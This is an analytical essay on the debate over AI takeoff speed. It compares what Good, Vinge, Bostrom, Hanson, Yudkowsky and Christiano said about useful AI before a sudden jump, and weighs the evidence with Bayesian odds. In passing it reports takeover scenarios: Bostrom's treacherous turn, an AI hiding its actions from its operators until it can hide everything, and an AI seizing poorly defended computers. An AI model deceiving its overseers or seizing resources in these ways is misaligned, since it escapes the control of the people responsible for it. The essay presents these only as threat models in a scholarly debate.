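# Useful AI before any takeoff: what it shows about theories of a sudden jump

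## The two views of takeoff and the question between them

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of about human ability to AI far beyond it. Most accounts start takeoff at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Many also say that recursive self-improvement plays a large part, with AI improving AI so that each gain speeds up the next. Writers who agree on this still disagree about how abrupt takeoff will be and how much AI will have changed the economy by the time it begins.

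The disagreement goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a blog. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up the gradualist side and restated it in a 2018 essay. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

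On the discontinuity view, takeoff will be a sudden jump, and no earlier system will have had nearly as large an effect. This is also called "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" or "foom". Yudkowsky is the view's best-known defender. When he and Christiano discussed the 2018 essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery and less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He also expected self-improvement to have a tipping point, like a nuclear pile, in which each neutron sets off reactions that release more neutrons. If each neutron has 1.001 successors on average, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. If each has 0.999, it shrinks by about the same factor, so a tiny difference in design makes a huge difference to the result. Alexander found the comparison confusing because AI research has no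 obvious counterpart to the loss of neutrons. In his view, any AI that can keep improving itself is already past the tipping point, and the open question is how fast it improves.

The gradualist view holds that slightly weaker AI will already have transformed the economy before the most powerful AI exists. Christiano, its best-known defender, reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky mostly accepted that weaker versions would come first but rejected the claim that their effects would be almost as large. He remarked that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. Christiano's position is usually called "slow takeoff", which is misleading because it predicts much faster growth than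 today's. World output, the total yearly production of the world economy, now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year span, which means growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

The dispute matters largely for practical reasons. Alexander explains that in a gradual takeoff, people would see the transformation coming, could test AI a little below human level, and would have time to involve governments. A sudden one would give little warning, so researchers would have to finish the safety work in advance, without trial and error.

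### What AI can do, what it earns and what it adds to output

Claims about "useful AI" before takeoff can refer to capability, revenue or output. Capability is what a system can do. Revenue is what customers pay for it, and young companies often quote annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, called gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and world output for all countries together. "Pre-takeoff impact" means any economic effect AI has before takeoff, whether measured by revenue, output or investment.

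Translation, an example Yudkowsky used in 2021, shows how AI can master a field while adding little to world output. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world's translators earn $50 billion a year and that a company then sells flawless machine translation to all their customers for $5 billion. The AI's revenue is a tenth of what people used to spend on translation. If every displaced translator finds equally well-paid work, the world gains about $45 billion of other goods and services, which is less than 0.05% of an economy of more than $100 trillion. Cheap translation might also bring new trade, but Yudkowsky expected such gains to stay limited, since many of the barriers to trade, migration and hiring across borders have nothing to do with language. He granted that the seller could make a lot of money but denied that world output would double.

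Surveys have since measured a real case. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and the share who refused each amount gave a demand curve. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50. Over 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to about $172 billion a year of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For revenue, the paper uses a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025, which excludes sales to businesses.

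The $172 billion is a rough estimate. The offers were hypothetical, and a minority of keen users account for most of the total, while the median user wanted only about $11. The estimate may also be too low, because 12% refused even $500 and the calculation counts nothing above that amount. But the gap between value and revenue is too wide for these uncertainties to explain, and the total has kept rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the survey, gives $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

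GDP misses most of this surplus because it values things at their price, and three quarters of the users in the March survey had no paid subscription. One attempt to count free services suggests that GDP is not missing a transformation of the economy. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, treats free media and information, including AI, as something users obtain by barter. Counting them would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to American growth between 2022 and 2025, up from 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. That addition is meaningful but far smaller than growth of 19% a year.

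Investment can mislead in the other direction, because people invest based on what they hope to earn. When Christiano predicted enormous spending on AI, Yudkowsky replied that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production.

Output can also lag behind capability for reasons particular to AI. Yudkowsky expected regulators to keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the cars worked. He also thought that an AI able to hide most, but not all, of its actions from its operators would wait to act until it could hide everything. Alexander gives a simpler example of how output could jump while capability grows at a constant rate. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

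### Two questions about the record

AI now has many paying customers, and no jump has occurred. Did the discontinuity view predict that AI would have little economic impact before the jump? And is useful AI without a jump evidence against the view, or has the view's trigger not yet been met? The trigger is the condition that, under a discontinuity view, must hold before the jump begins, such as an AI that can improve itself without human help.

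Whether the fast-takeoff view predicted little impact from earlier AI depends on what its holders wrote and which quantity they meant. Even Christiano, describing the fast scenario in 2018, allowed that weaker systems "may have significant impacts but they are nothing compared to" real AGI. Impacts that are tiny compared to AGI's could still support a large industry. In the same passage, he described growth jumping from 3% to 3,000% a year. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He mainly expected world output to stay on trend, growing about 5% a year, until AI killed everyone within seconds. This forecast concerns total output, so it would be wrong if that doubled in four years, but not if a company earned large profits from translation software.

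The question about the trigger is harder, because a discontinuity view can be consistent with the lack of a jump either because its trigger has not been met or because its holders never fixed one. A pile of uranium below critical size produces no chain reaction, and that is no evidence against nuclear physics. But if the physicist who predicted the reaction never said what the critical size was, no failed pile could count against the prediction, so it tells us little. Likewise, the lack of a jump so far is no evidence against a discontinuity view if its holders named a trigger that present AI plainly does not meet. If they move the trigger each time AI improves, their prediction is as uninformative as the physicist's.

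### How much an observation counts

Probability theory offers a way to say how strongly an observation favors one view over another. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, works with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. To take account of an observation, one multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is on one hypothesis than on the other:

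new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person thinks the two views of takeoff are equally likely and, for simplicity, rules out everything else. Their prior odds of a sudden jump are 1 to 1. They also think AI is certain to earn large sums before any jump if the gradualist view is true, and has an even chance of doing so if the discontinuity view is true. If AI then earns those sums, the likelihood ratio for the discontinuity view is 0.5 divided by 1, or one half. The odds become 1 to 2, and the probability of a sudden jump falls from 50% to 33%.

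The discontinuity view allowed for useful AI before a jump, so nothing in this example contradicted it. It still lost ground to the gradualist view, which required that outcome, because probabilities must add up to one. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares probability to a lump of clay that a forecaster has to spread over the possible outcomes, so clay on one outcome is not available for another. A theory compatible with every outcome can give each one only a little probability, and it gains less when one of them occurs than a theory that gave that outcome all of its probability. "If you are equally good at explaining any story, you have zero knowledge," Yudkowsky writes. The gradualist view gained more because it ruled out the alternative. If AI had stayed useless until the day of the jump, the gradualist view would have been refuted and the discontinuity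 view would have gained.

How much confidence in the discontinuity view should fall depends on how likely useful AI before a jump was under that view. The table is still based on the assumption that such AI was certain under the gradualist view, but it also includes a second person who began with 80% confidence in a jump.

| Probability of useful AI on the discontinuity view | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a jump, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
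|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9% | 29% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach opposite conclusions. In the middle row, the person who began undecided now favors the gradualist view, while the other still expects a jump.

The absence of a jump is a separate observation from AI's usefulness, and it barely changes the odds. As long as AI falls short of the trigger, both views predict no jump, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Nearly all the evidence must therefore come from AI's usefulness. Halving the odds again for every new report of high sales would also be wrong, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are independent of one another on each hypothesis, and one year's revenue is a very good guide to the next year's. AI might also level off and never take off, so the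 odds between the two views don't determine how probable either one is.

The largest difficulty is deriving the first column of the table. The claim that AI will shoot past human ability once it can redesign itself does not, on its own, imply any figure for chatbot sales in the years before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, a hypothesis often bears on evidence only together with auxiliary claims. For example, a diagnosis predicts a blood count only when combined with medical knowledge of how the disease affects blood. A theory of takeoff must be combined with beliefs about how much paid work AI can do without the ingredient that sets off the jump, how quickly firms adopt new tools, and how soon that ingredient will arrive.

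People who hold the same discontinuity view can differ widely in what they expected of AI before a jump. One may always have thought that narrow AI would translate, write code and answer customers at a profit, and that a jump needed something else. That person belongs in the top row and has almost nothing to revise. Another may have thought that fluent language and useful programming required the same general understanding that would set off the jump. For that person, useful AI without a jump is a serious surprise. It counts against the whole set of beliefs, and the holder can give up either the jump or the assumption about language, whichever seemed less secure beforehand. But someone who chooses the added assumptions after the revenue has arrived can place the view in any row of the table, so only beliefs that its holders had on record before then can fix the ratio.

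## 1965 to 2017: what early writers on an intelligence explosion said about useful AI before it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

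Writers over the next half century repeated and refined his argument. They cared mostly about what would follow the explosion and usually mentioned weaker machines only in passing.

### Useful machines before the explosion

Good gave two different answers about weaker machines, one of which concerned a machine of ordinary human ability. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building such a machine, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that it would be "uneconomical", but he guessed that if engineers could build it at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. If so, a human-level machine would hardly have a market, because anyone who could afford it could nearly afford the ultraintelligent machine that would start the explosion.

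Good's other answer was that, until the explosion, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people working closely with computers, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He mentioned a mathematician using a computer as "rough paper" and a chess player consulting one. He thought the feats of such teams would probably attract large grants by about 1980, and building an ultraintelligent machine would require such grants. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world another writer had put at £100 billion or more, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of one Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. He therefore expected computers to be useful for decades beforehand, though he wrote about research and grants, not sales.

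Good also assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would handle ordinary language with great ease, translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry. He reasoned that a machine needs language so that its instructor can teach it quickly. That makes language necessary for ultraintelligence, but he did not claim it would be sufficient, so his argument allows for fluent machines before the explosion.

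His remark about cost touches on an ambiguity in the phrase "human-level AI". The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which the researcher Katja Grace led online in 2014, distinguished a machine that matches people at any price from one that matches them for what it costs to hire a person. A machine that meets only the first standard could exist for years without a customer, but it could also start improving itself in that time if its owners were willing to pay for the computing.

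The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected much more from weaker machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As signs of its approach, he expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", truly productive work to fall to a smaller and more elite part of humanity, and new ideas to spread ever faster. He also thought each advance in automation gave its owner such an economic or military advantage that laws against it would only mean somebody else would make the advance.

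Vinge expected both this growing impact and a very sudden jump. He thought the triggering event would surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, whom he imagined protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic". The human era might be over a day or two later, or a month or two. These expectations are consistent only if the machines that replace workers differ in kind from the machine that causes the jump.

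For Vinge, profitable automation would not show that a jump was coming. He described an alternative future in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the work of designing it. Commercial signal processing "might be awesome" in that future too, but nothing would ever wake up. He said the sign of this future would be hardware performance leveling off in the early 2000s.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest description of a prosperous AI industry before a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he introduced the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. His illustration starts with years or decades in which AI systems "find increasing real-world application" in trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Some cause accidents, such as a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming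 traffic, and engineers find that smarter systems have fewer accidents. By the time somebody builds an AI that could become far more capable than people, large industries have a stake in going ahead, and decades of experience seem to show that more intelligence means more safety.

In this scenario, the commercial success of AI is part of what makes the jump dangerous, because people draw the wrong lesson from it. Bostrom didn't offer the scenario as a forecast, so we can't tell from it how likely he thought a large AI industry was. But it shows that four years before Christiano's essay, a leading writer on sudden takeoff saw no conflict between such a takeoff and a large AI industry.

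### Hanson's case for many small tools

Robin Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It may sell "some minor patents along the way", but it keeps its main improvements for its own developers until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

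The clearest early example of low economic impact before a takeover is UberTool, an imagined firm that has almost none. The scenario came from a critic who found the firm's plan implausible. Yudkowsky replied that an innovation would have to look much larger than farming before he believed in it. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about cash flows and return on investment, since people who believed in such a tool would not act that way. This suggests that he, too, expected the winning team to care little about sales. But UberTool is a single secretive firm, so its small revenue would be compatible with enormous sales of AI by everybody else.

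Hanson thought one real team had come close to the UberTool plan. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson reasoned that if a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group outpace the rest of the world, Engelbart's team should have done so. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

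In Hanson's account, AI has to be widely used before it can become very powerful, because it improves through use. Many firms make specialized tools, customers find the flaws, and the improvements spread. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI can become powerful by improving itself, so it doesn't need to be sold first.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how quickly AI could improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) summarized what he took to be Hanson's view, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, the first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work. As they become cheaper, they do more of it, and growth rises smoothly until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double.

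Hanson asked for historical evidence. He could not recall a small team that had gained sudden power from tools that rapidly improved one another, so such a case would have counted against him. He also said that the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when past wins make further wins easier. It shrinks when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. People can check for all of these conditions in the AI industry before any takeoff. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought that recursivity and the advantage from past wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

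Yudkowsky and Hanson were still arguing about evidence in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and surpassed every earlier program within weeks. Yudkowsky took it as support for his side, because a simple design had quickly overtaken centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman results on particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that even together they were not close to AGI. He wanted to see broad ability. Neither proposed using AI's earnings to settle the question.

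### What would make the jump sudden

The early texts rely on three mechanisms: feedback, a missing insight and one team's lead. A mechanism could imply that AI would have little economic impact before a takeoff, even if its author never mentioned the economy. For example, if every useful task required the missing insight, AI without it would be useless.

The fullest early account of feedback is Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson. When people improve a machine at a constant rate, its ability *y* grows in a straight line with time *t*:

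y = m × t

When the machine's ability also determines how fast it improves, the growth compounds, as when an investor puts the interest from a bond into more bonds:

dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(m × t)

An AI that rewrites itself would close several such loops at once. Yudkowsky argued that it would either quickly run out of improvements or explode. He thought it would improve at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

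A reader objected that *m* can take any value. Compound growth with a small *m* looks flat for a very long time, so the equation fits both fast and slow takeoffs until someone estimates *m*. Yudkowsky did not estimate it. He wrote that he did not believe anyone could predict the path of a takeoff quantitatively, so he kept to the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM". Nothing about earlier products follows from this kind of feedback, since a company can sell software that plays no part in improving itself.

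In one of Yudkowsky's examples, earlier sales cause the jump. An AI runs on a thousand processors and is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It could speed up by seizing poorly defended computers on the internet. It could also find an application with "effectively unlimited demand", rent a huge amount of computing power, and use only half of that power to pay its expenses. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it work ten times faster, which would cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also run on the additional computing power. He did not say how long such an AI might earn money before the jump, and a highly profitable AI product would fit the scenario.

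The missing insight in the same post is the ability to do AI theory the way human researchers do. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion when an AI could rewrite the standard AI textbook, although a cascade might start earlier. A commenter called Phil pointed out that waiting for an AI that capable might give people "years or decades of warning". Yudkowsky replied that human timescales are a very narrow target, and that an AI would either be held up by some bottleneck or be improving too fast for anyone to react. His answer leaves little time in which a self-improving AI is about as capable as a person. But an AI stuck at a bottleneck might still do useful work, and he did not discuss how much.

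Bostrom also allowed that a single missing insight could lead to a sudden jump. He described the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If programmers had long missed one idea, they might have perfected everything else in the meantime, so finding it could take an AI from below human level to far above it. How much AI would earn before then depends on how much paid work it could do without the idea. A chess program, for example, needs no understanding of the world. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky said in advance whether AI could do jobs such as programming or answering customers' questions without the missing idea.

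In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky set out three futures according to how much further improvement each improvement yields:

- In the "fizzle", each gain yields less than the one before. People can build human-level AI, but it is not worth the cost, and it does not replace most skilled mental work.
- In the "combustion", gains sustain one another at about the rate they do in today's economy. AI gradually takes over more of the world's work and growth speeds up. This is the view that he attributed to Hanson.
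- In the "explosion", each gain produces more than one further gain, and quickly. The first AI to reach this point rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and soon designs its own molecular factories.

Low economic impact appears only in the fizzle scenario, where no takeoff happens. The description of the explosion starts when the AI is already improving itself and leaves out the years before that.

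The report also uses Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile to show why the speed of each round matters as well as its yield. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 others on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, with the same rate of multiplication, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories resembles the slow reaction, while an AI that rewrites its own code resembles the fast one.

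How far one team can pull ahead depends on whether improvements spread to its rivals. China was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees never acquired the genes that improved human brains, and they fell further and further behind humans. Yudkowsky sketched a "local" takeoff, in which the leading projects keep their research secret and one of them finds an algorithm that the others lack. A rival that had been seven days behind would then be hopelessly behind. In his "global" takeoff, many AIs trade improvements and none can have an intelligence explosion alone. The local version requires the crucial algorithm to stay secret, but the leading team and its rivals could all sell ordinary products until the week one of them found it.

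### The closest thing to a forecast of low impact

The most direct prediction comes from Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013). Many people at the time blamed automation for the slow recovery of jobs after the 2008 recession. Yudkowsky rejected that explanation, and the essay's imaginary questioner then demands a prediction clear enough to be proved wrong later.

In an economic model of Hanson's, machines at first make workers more productive and raise their wages, and later replace workers and push wages down. Yudkowsky granted that this could happen if AI rose slowly past the equivalent of an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. But he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come first, leaving AIs of middling ability too little time to push people out of the world's workforce. Only advanced, general AI could automate most human labor, and such AI could also improve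 itself. An AI rewriting its own code would not face the years of delay that firms face in adopting a new technology.

This argument does connect a mechanism to the economy. If adoption is slow and self-improvement is fast, an AI could reach the trigger before its economic effects grow. One reader's comment gave some support to the claim that adoption is slow, recalling that computers had barely shown up in productivity statistics until the 1990s. The claim that self-improvement is fast assumes that AI good enough to replace most workers will be good enough to improve itself without them.

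The guess rules out mass replacement of human workers before the explosion but hardly addresses smaller effects. Yudkowsky thought that robotic cars might or might not arrive within about ten years and would take "another bite" out of human labor if they did. He called automation a weak force in any single year but a cumulative one over decades. He did not expect AI to be a significant cause of unemployment in the next fifteen years, or before about 2028. An industry with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales could develop without contradicting any of these views, as long as most people kept their jobs or found new ones.

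The technical report of the same year gives a second reason to expect a short period of near-human AI. Yudkowsky imagined that engineers needed eighty years to build an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans. He said it would be astonishing if they then needed another ninety to reach the human level, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Companies would therefore have little time to sell AI that was nearly as general as a person.

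Yudkowsky also wrote down how he would respond if this turned out to be wrong. If a visitor from the future told him that both stretches had taken equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. Their systems would resemble chess programs, which beat people at chess by methods that don't carry over to other tasks. Because he already held in 2013 that capable AI might fail to generalize, this response to the later record is not an excuse invented after AI began to bring in revenue. But it applies only to AI whose abilities are narrow, and an AI that does many kinds of work with one set of methods would weaken it.

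*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky's last major statement before 2018, argued that no warning sign would make it socially acceptable to react to AGI, as a fire alarm does for fire. The title refers to an experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. A student who is alone responds 75% of the time, but students in a group often sit still for fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky also argued that even experts often think a technology is decades away when it is five years away. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that unless people act despite the uncertainty, they will, in the average case, do nothing until "it's essentially over".

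Yudkowsky's essay is about what people believe and when they feel able to act, so it makes no forecast for the AI industry. It is in some tension with the gradualist view, though. If AI doubled world output in four years, most people would presumably take that as permission to react, and Yudkowsky expected nothing to give them that permission. Large chatbot sales would be consistent with the essay, since people could still disagree about what the sales meant.

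### The passages sorted by what they predict

The table sorts the passages by what they imply about AI's economic effect before the jump. "Permits either" means the passage's description of AI before the jump fits both low and growing impact.

| Text | Words on AI before or at the jump | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Good, on human-level machines | "uneconomical to build" | Predicts low impact, for this kind of machine only |
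| Good, on people working with computers | "likely to encourage the donation of large grants" | Predicts growing impact |
| Vinge | "automation replacing higher and higher level jobs" | Predicts growing impact |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson's UberTool | "may sell some minor patents along the way" | Predicts low impact, in a critic's picture of one firm |
| *Hard Takeoff* | "an application for which there is effectively unlimited demand" | Permits either |
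| *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the "explosion" | "able to vastly improve its intelligence relatively quickly" | Says nothing |
| *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* | "before there's time for moderately-advanced AIs to crowd humans out" | Predicts low impact, as a limit on the replacement of workers |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the treacherous turn | "find increasing real-world application" | Predicts growing impact, within a scenario |
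| *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* | "still seem decades away, five years before they show up" | Says nothing |

In 2013, Yudkowsky guessed that AI would not take over most human work before an intelligence explosion. This was a narrow prediction of low impact, since large AI revenues alone would not have refuted it. It conflicts with the gradualist view, and it would have been wrong if AI had made most workers redundant without a jump. In these passages, the writers who expected a jump gave no figures for AI's revenue or for world output in the years before it, and Vinge and Bostrom both described AI spreading through the economy until the jump came.

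## 2018 to 2020: Christiano's argument and the prediction he attributed to his opponents

Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on February 24, 2018. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mostly about what happens once an AI starts improving itself. Christiano thought the main disagreement was about the years before that. He gave the gradualist view a test stated in terms of world output, which the earlier texts lacked, and described what he thought the other side expected of AI in those years.

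### The argument from slightly worse versions

Christiano argued that a slightly less intelligent AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that it will have almost as large an effect on both growth and military power. If both claims are right, the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed, where "crazy stuff is already happening". He thought the history of technology supported this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

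The argument establishes the order of events but not how much time separates them. If the slightly worse AI came a week before the better one, Christiano's first claim would be true, but the economy would have had no time to change.

Christiano came closest to giving an interval when he discussed the cost of training. He reasoned that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", in return for six months of "absurd profits". This links his view to revenue, since investors who expect such profits will not wait to pursue them. But it assumes that half the money buys an AI with a large part of the power, which his opponents deny.

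### His replies to the arguments for a jump

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. He replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, and that abilities that are not being selected for can change very quickly. Companies will build AI to be useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. He thought an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would look nothing like a chimpanzee and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

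Christiano also argued that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is some evidence that intelligence comes in jumps, but only to a limited degree. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, a person gives a 25% chance to his explanation, under which evolution's indifference to technology would produce such a gap even if intelligence itself improves smoothly. The gap then has at least a 25% chance of appearing if intelligence improves smoothly, and at most a 100% chance if it comes in jumps. The likelihood ratio in favor of jumps is therefore at most 4, so a person who started at even odds can end no higher than 80%. The limit is much weaker for a reader who finds the explanation far-fetched. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans prove that a small change in design can make a huge range of abilities possible.

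Other people expected a jump because AGI might depend on one missing insight, which Christiano called "secret sauce". He replied that few technologies had worked that way and that AI applications so far had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked his opponents for their best historical examples.

A related argument concerns universality, the ability to learn anything given enough time. In this argument, AI is like a person with a handicap that shrinks each year, and the jump comes when the handicap disappears. Christiano objected that engineers can choose which weaknesses to keep. If universality is very useful, they will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so it will first appear in a weak form. He also suspected, though his case did not depend on it, that people could already have built a universal AI in 2018 and that nobody had bothered because it would have been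 extremely slow.

On deployment, Christiano replied that companies take a long time to put current AI to use and would deploy powerful AI quickly, so he expected an AI in between to take an intermediate time. On self-improvement, he replied that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it. He didn't specify how long the interval between them would be, and this omission matters more here than in his other replies. His reply would still be true even if the mediocre stage lasted only an hour, as it might under Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile.

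Christiano responded to the suggestion that AGI might emerge as a side effect of other research by saying that people would see it coming and invest heavily. He admitted that he did not yet understand the argument that understanding of the world tends to "click" all at once.

### The four-year doubling

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff asks whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, the yearly growth rate is

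growth = 2^(1/n) − 1

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any growing economy that doubled in a year would pass automatically, because it would also have at least doubled over any four-year interval containing that year.

The test is very hard to pass. In an economy of $100 trillion, ordinary growth of 3% a year adds about $13 trillion to yearly output over four years, while a doubling adds $100 trillion. AI would have to account for most of the remaining $87 trillion. An AI industry with sales of a few hundred billion dollars is far too small for that. But its small size doesn't refute the gradualist prediction, which can fail only when output starts to double within a single year, because the four-year doubling may still come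 before then.

Christiano's use of "slow" also differs from Bostrom's earlier one. Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, as AI Impacts notes. He would have called much of what Christiano called slow "moderate".

### What Christiano said the other side expected

Later writers would argue over what Christiano said his opponents believed, which he stated most clearly in a short summary posted with the essay. He expected weaker AI to have "radically transformed the world" before powerful AGI existed. He believed his opponents thought that some factors would make weak AI systems "radically less useful". He wrote that he was planning for a world "where everything is already going crazy", while they imagined "a world that looks kind of like 2018" in which somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over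 everyone else.

The essay's own version is milder, since it says weaker systems "may have significant impacts" that are tiny only compared with those of real AGI. The difference matters for judging the later record, because an AI industry worth a trillion dollars a year easily fits the essay's version but may not fit the summary. That depends on what it means for a world to look like 2018, since world output could be close to its old trend even if offices, schools and software companies had changed a lot.

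Christiano named and quoted nobody in either passage. He wrote that lots of people in AI safety held strongly opposing views, so he may have drawn on conversations with them, but he described none. He presented the prediction as what he believed others thought. He also said that he did not really understand the fast-takeoff view, that its core arguments were probably missing from his list or badly stated in it, and that he wanted somebody to explain them.

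The attribution is therefore best read as an inference from his own argument. If weaker AI comes first and is nearly as useful, there is no jump, so anyone who expects a jump but accepts that weaker AI comes first must think the weaker AI is much less useful. Christiano applied this reasoning to chimpanzees when he said that if the "crappier AGI" resembled a chimpanzee, it "wouldn't be very useful" and a fast takeoff would probably follow.

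The inference is sound, but it shows only that his opponents must expect a large gap between AGI and the AI that comes shortly before it. It leaves open how well that earlier AI would sell and what products would appear ten years before AGI. Vinge's account and Bostrom's scenario both had AI spreading through the economy until the jump, so the claim that the world would look unchanged is wrong about them. The claim is closer to Yudkowsky's guess in 2013 that an intelligence explosion would come before AI could push most people out of work.

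The first replies came within a week and neither accepted nor rejected the attribution. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, posted in March 2018, collected brief remarks by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares said that people usually applied the word "discontinuity" to misreadings of his position. He thought the key question was whether progress would come mainly from existing systems getting better or from new kinds of system that improve much faster. He gave the example of Google's search engine, whose quality rose very steeply between not working and working a little. He thought a new AI might sometimes pass all human knowledge "in an afternoon" soon after it started running.

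On Soares's account, the older systems could be worthless or could support a huge industry, because the jump comes from a different system. He gave this account years before chatbots had any sales, so he was not adjusting it to fit them. He did not discuss earnings, so it is weak evidence of what he expected AI to earn, but it shows that a leading defender of sudden takeoff described his view in a way that did not depend on weak AI being useless.

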